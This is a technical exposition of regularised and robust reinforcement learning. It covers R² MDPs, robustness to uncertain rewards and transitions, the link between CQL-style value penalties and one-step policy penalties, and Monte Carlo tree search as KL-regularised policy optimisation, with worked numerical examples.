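### A policy penalty as pessimism about rewards

Suppose that only the rewards are uncertain. At state s, the error e(a) in the reward for each action can be anything, as long as the square root of the sum of squared errors is at most α_r. The errors change the policy's average reward by the sum of π(a) e(a). The most damaging choice is

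e(a) = −α_r π(a) / ‖π_s‖,  where ‖π_s‖ = square root of the sum of π(a|s)²

and it costs the agent α_r ‖π_s‖. With α_r = 0.1, an agent that always takes the same action loses 0.1, because the opponent spends the whole budget on that action. If the agent splits evenly between two actions, the opponent has to split the budget too, and the agent loses only 0.071.

The robust Bellman update is therefore the ordinary one minus α_r ‖π_s‖, so this is a regularised MDP of the kind that Geist and colleagues analysed. Derman and colleagues prove more generally that, for any set of reward errors, the penalty equals the largest average loss that an error in the set can cause under the policy.

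They also start from familiar penalties and derive the uncertainty sets that produce them. For a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1, the reward error for action a can be any number at or above ln( μ(a)/π(a) ). In the worst case, each error takes its lowest value, and the average of these errors over the policy's actions is −KL(π ‖ μ).

At state B of the two-step example, the best penalised policy takes the rare action with probability 0.169, compared with 0.01 under the reference policy. The worst-case error for that action is ln(0.01/0.169) ≈ −2.825, so its reward falls from 3 to 0.175, while the common action's reward rises from 0 to 0.175. The opponent has therefore made the two actions equally good, and their shared value equals the target-penalty critic's value for B.

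It is odd that these sets depend on the policy, since a planner would normally decide what might be wrong before choosing what to do. For KL, a fixed set gives the same penalty. It contains all errors for which

sum over actions of μ(a) × exp( −e(a) ) ≤ 1

Errors in this set can lower an action's reward by at most ln(1/μ(a)), which is 4.6 for the rare action at B and 0.01 for the common one. A KL penalty therefore suits someone who trusts the rewards of common actions but doubts those of rare ones.

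The entropy bonus fits this reading less well. Its errors are at least ln(1/π(a)), which is never negative, so even the worst rewards in the set are at least as high as the nominal ones. Measuring KL from the uniform policy instead lowers every error by ln |A|, so rewards can fall below their nominal values. As with SimpleChain, this shift matters only if episodes can end.

Other researchers had found parts of this link. *Regularized policies are reward robust* (Husain and colleagues, 2021) connected policy penalties in general to uncertain rewards, which gives soft actor-critic a robust interpretation. *Your policy regularizer is secretly an adversary* (Brekelmans and colleagues, 2022) obtained the same worst-case rewards for KL and Tsallis entropy, though with larger uncertainty sets. *Maximum entropy RL (provably) solves some robust RL problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2022) showed that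 entropy methods solve certain robust problems with either uncertain rewards or uncertain transitions. Derman and colleagues object that Husain and colleagues' formulation does not lead to Bellman equations, and that Eysenbach and Levine treat the two uncertainties separately, leaving open what happens when both are present.

The argument from uncertain rewards supports a target penalty rather than a policy-only one. If every reward may be wrong, the value of an action should include the possible loss at each later state it leads to. An agent with a policy-only penalty plans as though only the present reward could be wrong.

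The equivalence also simplifies learning. Some earlier robust methods drew transitions from many candidate models and trained on the worst outcome. For reward errors of limited size, Derman and colleagues derive a policy gradient that needs only transitions from the nominal model. The gradient subtracts α_r π(a|s)/‖π_s‖ from each action's value, so the penalty is largest for the actions the policy favours most.

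### Uncertain transitions bring in the value function

An error in the transition probabilities hurts only through the values of the states that the agent reaches. Let e(s′|a) be the error in the probability of reaching s′ after action a, and let α_P limit the square root of the sum of squared errors over all actions and next states. The errors change the expected future value by

γ × sum over a and s′ of π(a|s) × e(s′|a) × v(s′)

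The most damaging errors are proportional to −π(a|s) v(s′), and they cost γ α_P ‖π_s‖ ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of squared values over all states. Adding the loss from the rewards gives the R² Bellman operator:

T_π v(s) = average of q(s, a) over the actions of π − ‖π_s‖ ( α_r + α_P γ ‖v‖ )

R² stands for "twice regularised", because the subtracted term depends on both the policy and the value function. (The "value regularisation" here is a term inside the Bellman target, not a penalty on the estimates like CQL's.)

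Take a problem with 25 states, γ = 0.9, α_r = 0.1, α_P = 0.02 and ‖v‖ = 10, which is what we get if every state is worth 2. The bracket is then

0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.28

A deterministic policy has ‖π_s‖ = 1 and loses 0.28 at each step. A uniform policy over four actions has ‖π_s‖ = 0.5 and loses 0.14. If the values double, the bracket rises from 0.28 to 0.46, and spreading probability evenly saves 0.23 instead of 0.14. Spreading helps more when values are larger because ending up in the wrong state can then lose more.

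How far does the policy actually spread? Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, found the answer. (This is Navdeep Kumar, not the Kumar of conservative Q-learning.) Write σ for the bracket. The state's penalised value x solves

sum over actions with q(a) > x of ( q(a) − x )² = σ²

and the best policy takes each of those actions with probability proportional to q(a) − x. Unlike the best policy under a KL penalty, it never takes an action worth less than x. For four actions worth 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.5, the probabilities are:

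| Source of the penalty | σ | Action worth 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward errors only | 0.10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward and transition errors, ‖v‖ = 10 | 0.28 | 57% | 33% | 9% | 0% |
| Reward and transition errors, ‖v‖ = 20 | 0.46 | 47% | 33% | 20% | 0% |

How the policy spreads probability across actions depends on how we measure the errors. If the limit applies to each error separately instead of to the sum of squares, the opponent can lower the value of every action by the full amount, and Kumar and colleagues show that the best policy is deterministic again. If the limit applies to the sum of absolute errors, the policy chooses among the best few actions with equal probability. So a robust planner has a reason to randomise only if the opponent must divide a limited budget among the actions in a way that makes randomising reduce the harm.

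The value-dependent term may not really be a second penalty, because once the values have converged, ‖v‖ is a constant, and a plain policy penalty with a coefficient of 0.28 would give the same policy. The R² operator sets this coefficient, which cannot be calculated in advance without knowing the values. TD3+BC already scales its penalty by the average size of Q. The robust argument gives a reason for this practice and shows which part of the coefficient should grow.

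### How large can the errors be?

Because ‖v‖ appears inside the operator, the convergence proof for regularised MDPs no longer applies as it stands. Suppose two guesses at the values differ by at most D at any state. The ordinary part of the update shrinks this difference to at most γD. But the norms of the two guesses can differ by as much as √|S| × D, where |S| is the number of states, so the results can differ by up to

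γ ( 1 + α_P √|S| ) × D

The updates are sure to converge if this factor is below 1. Derman and colleagues therefore require, for some margin ε above zero,

α_P ≤ ( 1 − γ − ε ) / ( γ √|S| )

and the difference then shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − ε per round.

In the example, the right-hand side is (0.1 − ε)/4.5, which approaches 0.0222 as ε goes to zero. An α_P of 0.02 therefore satisfies the condition only if ε is 0.01 or less. With ε = 0.01, each round is guaranteed to multiply the error by at most 0.99, instead of the usual 0.9, so reducing an error to a hundredth of its original size may take about 460 rounds instead of 44.

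The limit tightens quickly as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, α_P must be below 0.002 for 25 states and below about 0.0001 for 10,000 states. The limit depends on the number of states partly because of the chosen norm, since small errors at many states can add up to a lot of probability. If α_P limits the sum of absolute errors instead, the bound is (1 − γ − ε)/γ for any number of states, which is still only about 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

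The other part of the condition ensures monotonicity, which means that raising the value of any state never lowers the updated value of another. The proof that the greedy policy is optimal relies on this. The requirement is

α_P ≤ minimum over u and w of [ sum over a and s′ of u(a) × P₀(s′|s, a) × w(s′) ]

where P₀ is the nominal transition model, and u and w are lists of non-negative numbers whose squares sum to 1. Derman and colleagues call the meaning of this expression unclear, but it has a simple one. Numbers of this kind always add up to at least 1, so the sum can't be smaller than the smallest transition probability out of s. It reaches that minimum when u and w each put all their weight on one entry.

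So α_P can't exceed the smallest probability of moving from s to any state under any action. In the 25-state example, α_P = 0.02 is allowed only if every action leads to every state with probability at least 2%. If any move is impossible, the limit is zero, so no positive α_P meets the condition in an ordinary grid world, where the agent moves only to neighbouring squares.

The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so an algorithm that violates it may still work. But the failure it rules out can happen. Suppose all 25 states are worth 2, and the value of a square that the agent can't reach from s rises to 4. Then ‖v‖ rises from 10 to 10.58, and the penalty on a deterministic policy at s rises from 0.28 to 0.29, which makes s look worse even though the change is irrelevant to it.

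### Errors that do not add up to a probability

Kumar and colleagues traced this kind of behaviour to the uncertainty set. Derman and colleagues limit the size of the transition errors but don't require the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. In the example with every state worth 2, the worst errors for a deterministic policy lower each of the 25 next-state probabilities by 0.004, so they sum to 0.9, as if the agent had a 10% chance of vanishing. The loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.18, which equals the transition part of the penalty. Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81 would have the same effect.

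No real transition error could cost anything in this example, because it makes no difference where the agent ends up. Kumar and colleagues therefore require the errors for each action to sum to zero, so that any probability taken from one state goes to another. This replaces ‖v‖ in the penalty with

κ(v) = square root of the sum over states of ( v(s) − average of v )²

which measures how much the values differ from one another. If every state is worth 2, κ(v) = 0 and only the reward penalty of 0.1 remains. If ‖v‖ is still 10 but the values average 1.6, then κ(v) = 6 and the bracket is 0.1 + 0.018 × 6 = 0.208.

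The correction also removes an arbitrary dependence on the scale's zero point. Adding a constant to every reward raises all the values, and if they rise from 2 to 12, the original bracket grows from 0.28 to 1.18 although no transition has become riskier. The corrected one stays at 0.1. (TD3+BC's weight has the same defect.)

Kumar and colleagues also rule out errors that make impossible moves possible. The spread then covers only the states that the agent can reach from s, which makes the penalty local. If a rover in open ground can reach four squares worth 5 each, the spread is zero and there is no transition penalty. Beside a rock, where one of the four squares is worth −10, the spread is about 13, and with α_P = 0.02 and γ = 0.9 a deterministic policy loses another 0.23. A local penalty is much closer to what people want from a robust planner than one that depends on the values of all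 states.

The restriction protects the planner only against outcomes that have nonzero probability in the nominal model. If a move always succeeds in that model, the set contains no errors at all. The errors must also be small enough to keep every probability above zero. If a move succeeds 80% of the time and slips left or right 10% of the time each, α_P can be at most about 0.12.

When every model in the set is valid, the robust update shrinks differences by a factor of γ per round, just as the ordinary update does. It is also fast to compute. With 50 states and 10 actions, Kumar and colleagues' value iteration took 2.4 times as long as ordinary value iteration for sets that limit the sum of squares. For sets that limit the sum of absolute errors, it took 1.2 times as long, while standard linear programming took 4.9 million times as long. Derman and colleagues acknowledge the correction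 and note that it gives less conservative policies but requires some extra computation.

### Planning and learning with the R² term

Modified policy iteration, a standard planning method, alternates between finding the best policy for the current values and applying the evaluation update m times. Derman and colleagues' R² version uses the R² operator for both steps. Finding the policy with a shared budget at each state requires a projection onto the set of probability distributions, which takes time proportional to the number of actions, while with separate budgets picking the best action is enough.

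The method was timed on a 5 × 5 grid with γ = 0.9. The agent starts on a random square, and an episode ends at one of two squares, with rewards of 1 and 10. The table gives the seconds until convergence, averaged over five runs. "Evaluation" means finding the values of the uniform policy.

| Task | Ordinary | R² | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 0.008 | 0.02 | 54.8 |
| Policy iteration, m = 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 118.6 |
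| Policy iteration, m = 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 98.1 |

R² evaluation was 2,740 times as fast as robust evaluation and reached the same values. But the robust method used a general-purpose solver at every update, and faster specialised solvers exist for some uncertainty sets, so the speed advantage over the best robust method would be smaller.

The errors allowed in this test were also tiny, with α_r = 0.001 and α_P = 0.00001. No state is worth more than 10, so ‖v‖ is at most 50 and the penalty is at most about 0.0015 per step. The experiment shows that the R² method is fast, but the penalty is too small to show that the resulting policy is any better. When Derman and colleagues increased the limits, the two methods' results still matched for uncertain rewards but diverged for uncertain transitions. They attribute this to the solver's approximation errors and to not requiring probabilities to sum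 to 1.

R² Q-learning needs no model of the environment. After each transition, it moves Q(s, a) a little towards

r + γ × ( highest Q at s′ ) − α_r − γ α_P ‖v‖

where v is the highest Q at each state. Derman and colleagues prove that this converges to the robust values under the usual conditions, which include visiting every state and action infinitely often.

Derman and colleagues tested R² Q-learning on a 10 × 10 grid where a rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks, and shorter paths are riskier. Ordinary and R² Q-learning both reached the highest reward within 4 seconds, while robust Q-learning took more than two minutes. They then made the rover move at random more often than in training. The R² and robust policies performed about equally well, and both were less sensitive to the change than the ordinary policy.

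For larger problems, they added the term to double DQN, a version of DQN that uses separate networks to choose and to evaluate the best next action. The algorithm can't sum the squared values of infinitely many states, so it sums over a random batch of recorded states and smooths the result over time. This estimate grows with the size of the batch, so the same α_P gives a stronger penalty with a larger batch. A training step took about 0.25 milliseconds for the ordinary method, 0.8 for R² and 7.7 for the robust method.

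The three tasks were CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. All three methods did about equally well in training, except on MountainCar, where R² did best. When Derman and colleagues then changed physical quantities such as gravity and mass, R² and robust double DQN generally performed better than the ordinary method, although changing the pole's mass in CartPole affected all three alike. R² was also much less sensitive than the other two to changes in gravity on MountainCar. When the physics changed abruptly at the twentieth step of an episode, the advantage of R² and robust double DQN over the ordinary method grew with the size of the change.

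These results are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem. All the experiments used separate budgets for each action, so the penalty did not favour randomised policies, and the experiments did not test how values interact with spreading probability across actions. Because the budgets were also equal across states and actions, the R² term subtracts the same amount from every target at convergence, which makes it a fixed penalty per step.

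A fixed penalty per step matters only if episodes end. In the three physical tasks, the reward is almost a fixed amount per step until the episode ends, so a small extra penalty leaves the best policy unchanged. In the rover task, the penalty gives the agent a reason to hurry, which is the risky choice. The measured robustness probably comes from some effect of the term on training, or partly from chance, since the physical tasks had only five seeds each.

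The method would be more useful if the budgets α_r and α_P were larger for actions with few records, because the penalty would then steer the agent towards actions with better evidence. CQL's penalty can't do this because it ignores the number of records. Kumar and colleagues' local spread would also distinguish between states, even with equal budgets.

### Adding a reference policy to worst-case planning

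The R² penalty pushes the policy towards the uniform one, but a hospital would rather stay close to its doctors' current practice. Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, combine a KL penalty towards any chosen reference policy with planning for the worst transitions. For a task with a fixed number of steps, their Bellman equations are

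Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + minimum over P in the set of ( average of V(s′) under P )

V(s) = average of Q(s, a) over the actions of π − β KL(π ‖ μ)

The best policy is again proportional to μ(a|s) × exp( Q(s, a)/β ), where Q is now the robust Q. The minimisation lowers the value of actions that depend on uncertain transitions, and the KL term keeps the policy near the reference even where the transitions are certain. The two are set separately, and the coefficient β doesn't change with the values.

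The uncertainty set contains only valid probability distributions. It limits their total variation distance from the nominal model, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Gu and colleagues assume that the task has a fail state, such as a crash, with no reward and no way out. The opponent moves the permitted share of probability from the best outcomes to this state. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 4, for an average of 7. If the opponent can move 0.1 of the probability, the worst case is 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 6. The set allows for failure even if the nominal model gives it zero probability, so it covers the unforeseen outcomes that Kumar and colleagues' restriction leaves out.

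In another version, the opponent can move any amount of probability but incurs a penalty of σ per unit moved. The minimisation then reduces to capping the value of every next state at σ. With σ = 6, the same action is worth (6 + 4)/2 = 5. A smaller σ makes the agent more cautious, and a σ above the highest value has no effect.

The DR-RPO algorithm learns by interacting with the nominal environment and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Its average shortfall over K episodes provably falls in proportion to 1/√K, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that transitions have a known linear structure and that every policy explores the environment to some extent. An earlier robust method without the policy penalty had a guarantee of the same order.

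Gu and colleagues tested DR-RPO on a small simulated problem with five states, sixteen actions and three steps, using a uniform reference policy. After training, they changed the transitions so that the best first action became the opposite of the original best. DR-RPO performed better than three methods that ignore uncertainty, particularly when the change was large. It only matched or slightly beat a robust method that had no policy penalty, so most of the gain came from training against worst-case transitions. The KL term did not hurt performance, but it could do little to improve it with a uniform reference policy.

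Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, bring a similar combination to offline learning. Their update is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × minimum over P in the set of ( average under P of β ln [ sum over a′ of μ(a′|s′) exp( Q(s′, a′)/β ) ] )

The uncertainty set consists of several models of the environment trained on the same data, and the algorithm uses whichever model gives the lowest target. This update provably shrinks differences between value estimates by a factor of γ per round. The models agree where data are plentiful, so taking the minimum changes little, but they disagree where data are scarce, which lowers the value. As with an ensemble of critics, this gives no protection if all the models make the same mistake.

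The reference μ is the agent's own previous policy, which guarantees that the unpenalised worst-case return never falls from one round to the next. The previous policy has no divergence from itself, so its worst-case return is the same with or without the penalty. The new policy maximises the penalised worst-case return, so it scores at least as high as the previous policy. The penalty is never negative, so removing it cannot lower the new policy's return.

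On eighteen D4RL locomotion datasets, the method averaged 89.1, compared with 73.7 for CQL and 88.2 for PMDB, which plans for a chosen percentile of the plausible models instead of the worst. When Lin and colleagues picked a model at random instead of the worst one, scores fell on all eighteen datasets, by more than 10% on half of them, and varied more between runs. They ran no matching test without the KL term, so the experiment clearly supports planning for the worst transitions but doesn't show how much the policy penalty adds.

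## Can a policy penalty and a value penalty give the same policy?

At state B of the two-step example, the penalised critic in conservative Q-learning (CQL) and the critic in a one-step method both give a value of 0.03. Eysenbach and colleagues prove more generally that, with a particular loss and coefficient, an agent that penalises its value estimates learns exactly the same policy as one that penalises only its policy.

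### One-step reinforcement learning

The agent with the policy penalty uses one-step reinforcement learning. Its critic first learns Q^μ, the action values of the behaviour policy μ. The Bellman target is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the recorded action at s′, so the critic never has to guess the value of an unseen action. The actor then chooses π to maximise, at each state,

average of Q^μ(s, a) over the actions of π − β KL(π ‖ μ)

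An ordinary actor-critic method would now evaluate the new policy and improve it again, but a one-step method stops here. As *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) points out, a one-step critic estimates each action's value as if the old behaviour resumed right after it. The new policy can still outperform everything in the data, because it chooses an improved action at every state and so can combine actions from different recorded runs.

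### A critic trained as a classifier

The agent with the value penalty uses classifier actor-critic, an algorithm that Eysenbach and colleagues designed for the proof and don't expect to outperform existing ones. It assumes that all rewards are positive, so every Q is positive and Q/(Q + 1) lies between 0 and 1, like a probability. The critic can then use the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers:

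−y ln( Q/(Q + 1) ) − ln( 1/(Q + 1) )

where y is the Bellman target. The loss is lowest at Q = y, as with squared error. The actor maximises the average of ln Q instead of Q. The penalty resembles CQL's but acts on a logarithm:

λ × [ average of ln(Q + 1) over the actions of π − average of ln(Q + 1) over the actions of μ ]

### Why the policies coincide

Suppose the critic is a table and λ = 1. The data contain action a with frequency μ(a), so part of the loss cancels against the penalty's second term, and the critic minimises

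sum over actions of  μ(a) y(a) [ ln(Q(a) + 1) − ln Q(a) ] + π(a) ln(Q(a) + 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to Q(a) to zero gives

Q(a) = y(a) × μ(a)/π(a)

The next Bellman target averages these estimates over the learned policy's actions, which multiplies each one by π(a′|s′). That factor cancels the π in the denominator:

y(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average over s′ of [ sum over a′ of μ(a′|s′) y(s′, a′) ]

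This is the behaviour policy's own Bellman equation, so y = Q^μ. The critic set out to evaluate π and ends up with the values of μ, multiplied by μ/π. The actor's objective is therefore

average of ln( Q^μ μ/π ) over the actions of π = average of ln Q^μ over the actions of π − KL(π ‖ μ)

which is the one-step objective with β = 1 and ln Q^μ in place of Q^μ. Both agents learn the policy proportional to μ(a|s) × Q^μ(s, a). (The published theorem has a stray logarithm in the denominator, ln π instead of π, but the proof has the correct ratio. The paper also writes β for the behaviour policy.)

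At B, the common action's reward is 0 but must be positive, so we add 1 to both rewards. The weights are then 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, and the policy takes the rare action 3.9% of the time. The penalised critic gives both actions a value of 1.03, the behaviour policy's average reward.

Under CQL, an actor that treated the current value estimates as fixed moved twice as far from the reference as the policy that maximises the penalised return. Here the two policies are the same. The actor stops moving when its estimates are equal for all actions, and these estimates, μQ^μ/π, are equal only if π is proportional to μQ^μ.

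The shared policy tends to be cautious. If two equally common actions are worth 100 and 90, it takes the better one only 52.6% of the time. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the policy, but adding a constant does. Adding 0.1 to the rewards at B instead of 1 makes the rare action's probability 23.8%, and adding 10 makes it 1.3%. The constant changes the policy in Eysenbach and colleagues' theorem, although they treat it as harmless because it doesn't change the optimal policy.

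The paper proves matching results for two algorithms that already train their critics with cross-entropy. One learns to reach specified goals, and the other learns from examples of success.

### Tests on grids

Eysenbach and colleagues first tested classifier actor-critic on 5 × 5 grids with five actions (four moves and staying put). In two of the three tasks, the penalties lowered the return. In the third, the data consisted of a single ten-step path to the goal. Without a penalty the agent overrated actions it had never seen, while both penalised agents learned to follow the path. Across the three tasks, the two agents' action probabilities matched with an R² of at least 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. (This R² has nothing to do with R² MDPs.)

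The theorem is proved, so the match should be near-perfect, and the test mainly shows that training can reach the predicted solution. Simply alternating actor and critic updates did not converge, because nothing keeps the actor at the point where all the estimates are equal, and it overshoots. Eysenbach and colleagues had to train the critic on a moving average of the policy instead.

The comparison with CQL is more informative, because CQL uses squared error and falls outside the theorem. In another grid, a square with a reward of −10 lies next to the best square, which has a reward of +1. The data came from an agent moving at random, which often entered the −10 square when it was near the best one. One-step learning therefore moved away from the best square in three places where the best policy moves towards it. CQL made the same mistake with a coefficient of 10 but behaved like ordinary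 Q-learning with a coefficient of 0.1.

Eysenbach and colleagues then moved the good and bad squares at random to make 100 similar problems. They looked only at states where CQL's action was not the best one, and counted how often one-step learning chose the same action. In the vast majority of problems, the agreement was well above the 20% that random choice would give. Some of this agreement may come from the shared dataset, since both methods favour actions that are common in it.

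In the original grid, one-step learning matched CQL most closely when CQL's coefficient was 10, a moderate value. Agreement fell at larger values, where CQL simply imitates the data, although one-step learning's heavy restriction might suggest a closer match there.

### Tests on robot data

In the last tests, Eysenbach and colleagues compared the return each critic predicted with the return its policy earned. They used four D4RL datasets, five seeds for each, and existing implementations of both methods with default settings. One-step learning underestimated the return on all four datasets. CQL, which is known mainly for its guarantee against overestimation, overestimated it on two. They suggest that the coefficients that work well in practice are too small for the guarantee to hold, or that training had not converged.

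In one-step learning, the critic predicts the old policy's return, so it underestimates the new policy's return whenever the new policy is better. The low prediction is useful as a cautious forecast, but it doesn't measure how good the new policy is.

They also measured the squared distance between the CQL actor's actions and the recorded ones. This distance fell during training on all four datasets, although on one it began to rise again after half a million steps. CQL's actor had no penalty of its own during this period, so the critic was moving its actions towards the data. A direct penalty on the actor gave errors about a third as large. These results support the idea that penalising values restrains the policy, but they are weak evidence for the theorem, since any method that lowers the values of unseen actions should have some effect like this.

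### Other coefficients and squared error

For a general λ, the classifier critic settles at

Q(a) = y(a) × μ(a) / [ (1 − λ) μ(a) + λ π(a) ]

and π no longer cancels in the next target. Suppose λ = 0.5, the behaviour policy splits 50/50 and the learned policy splits 90/10. The weights on the next state's two actions are then 0.643 and 0.167. They add up to 0.81, so the target shrinks the future value by 19% because the agent will depart from the data there. At λ = 1 the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the future departure costs nothing. With λ above 1, the estimate for an action that the policy takes rarely enough can grow without limit.

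In a grid test, agreement between the two agents was highest at λ = 1. Eysenbach and colleagues extend the theorem to weaker policy penalties by also changing the policy that supplies the next action in the Bellman target. (Their labels are reversed, so the setting they say recovers the main theorem switches the penalty off.) The altered critic still learns Q^μ, so the extension never covers more than one step of improvement.

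For squared error, the paper is less clear. It explains that the proof needs cross-entropy to produce the ratio μ/π, then says that the extended result also holds for squared error and omits the proof. CQL's formula for a table, Q(a) = y(a) − λ(π(a)/μ(a) − 1), shows what does carry over. Suppose the actor has settled and every action at a state has the same estimate. As at B, that estimate equals the behaviour policy's average of y. If this holds at every state, y is again Q^μ, and

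π(a) = μ(a) × [ 1 + ( Q^μ(a) − V^μ )/λ ]

where V^μ is the behaviour policy's value at the state. This is also a one-step policy, but with a chi-squared penalty instead of KL. At B, it gives 0.01 × (1 + 2.97/0.2) = 0.1585, as before.

A KL coefficient of about 1.03 would give the same probability at B, but not elsewhere. If the rare action's reward were 6, CQL would take it 31% of the time and the KL agent 78%.

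The formula holds only if λ is large enough to keep every probability non-negative. Below that point, the policy gives some actions zero probability, the critic's values rise above the behaviour policy's, and CQL starts to perform several steps of policy improvement. This fits the grid results, where CQL behaves like Q-learning at small coefficients, like a one-step method at moderate ones and like imitation at very large ones.

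All of this assumes exact values stored in tables. In a neural network, updating the estimate for one action also changes the estimates for others. Sampling errors also affect the two methods differently because their critics train towards different targets.

### Tasks that need several improvements

In the two-step example, no coefficient makes the one-step agent prefer going right. It goes left at A for a reward of 0.3, and a smaller β only makes it more certain to do so. CQL's preference, however, changes with its coefficient. With λ = 0.02, it values B at 1.02, goes right, takes the rare action every time and earns 3.

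*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) shows the same failure in a U-shaped maze. The data contain one good path and 99 runs of random actions. A one-step critic gives squares far from the goal almost no value, because an agent acting at random would rarely reach the goal from them, and the resulting policy is poor.

They also compared methods on D4RL. The table gives average scores.

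| Datasets | One-step | TD3+BC | CQL | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 locomotion | 76.1 | 75.3 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
| 2 small mazes | 62.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 74.9 |
| 4 medium and large mazes | 0.1 | 3.5 | 36.4 | 57.1 |

The locomotion data contain many nearly optimal runs, so one improvement step is enough. The larger mazes have few or none, so the agent has to join pieces of different runs. In the abstract of another version of *A Connection between Actor Regularization and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the reported benefits of both penalties may come more from implementation details than from a better objective. The locomotion scores are consistent with that, but the difference between 0.1 and 36.4 is hard to explain that way. Still, TD3+BC takes many improvement steps and nearly fails, so repeated improvement isn't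 enough by itself.

Repeated policy improvement can also make the policy worse. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compares one step, five steps and continual updates using the same KL penalty on the actor, with each version tuned over six coefficients. On medium-quality data from the hopping robot, one step scored 83.3, five steps 53.0 and continual updates 54.2. On random data from the running robot, scores rose with more updates, from 6.9 for one step to 13.7 for five steps and 16.3 for continual updates.

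Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain that each further step of policy improvement spreads the reward signal more widely but also spreads the critic's errors, and a policy trained repeatedly on the same data keeps favouring the same actions that the critic overrates. They illustrate this with a 15 × 15 grid that has one good square and many bad ones with noisy rewards. When the data came from a policy that was 20% optimal and 80% random, one step did best. When they replaced the optimal part with the worst possible policy, several steps did far better. The data then covered the noisy squares well, which reduced the errors, and the behaviour policy rarely reached the good square, so its values were a poor guide.

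When the values are accurate, one step of policy improvement often gets close to the best return. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) classifies problems by how many rounds of value iteration they need, starting from a random policy's values, before the greedy policy is optimal. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), more than half of the benchmark problems needed no rounds to get within 5% of the best return, and many others needed only a few.

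One step of policy improvement can also achieve more if the agent makes fewer decisions. SHARSA, from *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), combines imitation with a critic for the behaviour policy, but it mainly chooses a subgoal several steps ahead, which reduces the number of decisions. In the two-step example, an agent that chose once among complete plans would see that one of them earns 3.

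Larger networks may help too. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to move boxes on a grid, then tested them on unseen combinations of start and goal. Critics trained on complete observed returns did only slightly worse than critics trained on Bellman targets, and network size mattered much more than the choice between them. But the agents kept collecting data and improving, so the result doesn't show that a single improvement on a fixed dataset would be enough.

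### Strength or kind?

If the policy penalty and the value penalty differed only in strength, we could reproduce either agent's policy by adjusting the other's coefficient. The choice at A already rules this out when values are exact. The table has only one score per method, so showing the same for neural networks would require testing both methods on the larger mazes across the full range of coefficients. The experiment would also need datasets of increasing size from the same behaviour policy. If the gap between the methods closed as the data grew, that would suggest it came from errors in the critics, while a gap that remained would suggest it came from the number of improvement steps.

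The number of penalised policy steps can matter even when the critic stays the same. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) proves that two steps, with the second penalised for distance from the result of the first, can reach policies that no single step can reach. The proof uses squared distance. With KL and no restriction on the policy, two steps on the same critic multiply two exponentials, which is equivalent to one step with a smaller coefficient. In the paper's experiments with TD3+BC, chains of four actors coped much better with weak penalties than a single actor did. But penalising each actor's distance from the previous actor was no better on average than penalising every later actor's distance from the first, so the gain may have had another cause.

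CQL's return estimates provide another test of whether it behaves like a one-step method. Under the theorem, the penalised critic's average estimate at each state equals the behaviour policy's value, so an agent that improves on the data should underestimate its return. CQL overestimated its return on two of the four robot datasets. Unless the policies it learned from those two datasets were worse than the ones that collected the data, CQL was not behaving like a one-step method on them.

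Implicit Q-learning allows a more direct test because its setting τ changes the critic without changing the actor's loss. At τ = 0.5, the critic averages over the recorded actions, which makes it a one-step critic. As τ approaches 1, the critic moves towards the value of the best recorded action, and so towards many steps of improvement. Kostrikov and colleagues found that a high τ was crucial in the mazes, as we would expect if the one-step critic, rather than the strength of the penalty, causes the failure there.

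## Does planning by search need penalised values?

A planner with a model of the environment doesn't have to learn action values in advance, because it can compute them when needed by trying sequences of actions in the model. Its designer still has to choose how closely it should follow a reference policy, and the penalty for departing from that policy can again apply to the choice of actions alone or to the values as well.

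The main method is Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current state (the root), the planner runs many simulations, which together build a tree of possible futures. Each simulation moves down the tree, choosing actions by a selection rule, until it reaches a state that isn't in the tree yet. The planner adds that state and estimates its value with a neural network or by playing on at random. It then uses the result to update the value estimate of every state on the path, a step called the backup. After the last simulation, the planner chooses an action at the root. The selection rule corresponds to the actor in an actor-critic method, and the backup corresponds to the critic.

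### The penalty inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, guides its search with a policy network. The network's probabilities μ(a|s) are known as the prior. At each state the search picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c × μ(a|s) × √N / ( 1 + n(a) )

where n(a) counts the earlier simulations that took action a at this state, N is the total over all actions, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. AlphaZero's designers wrote this formula by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it contains a KL penalty.

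Let π̂(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (|A| + N) be an action's share of the visits, with one extra visit per action. The selection rule then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + β_N × μ(a) / π̂(a),  where β_N = c √N / (|A| + N)

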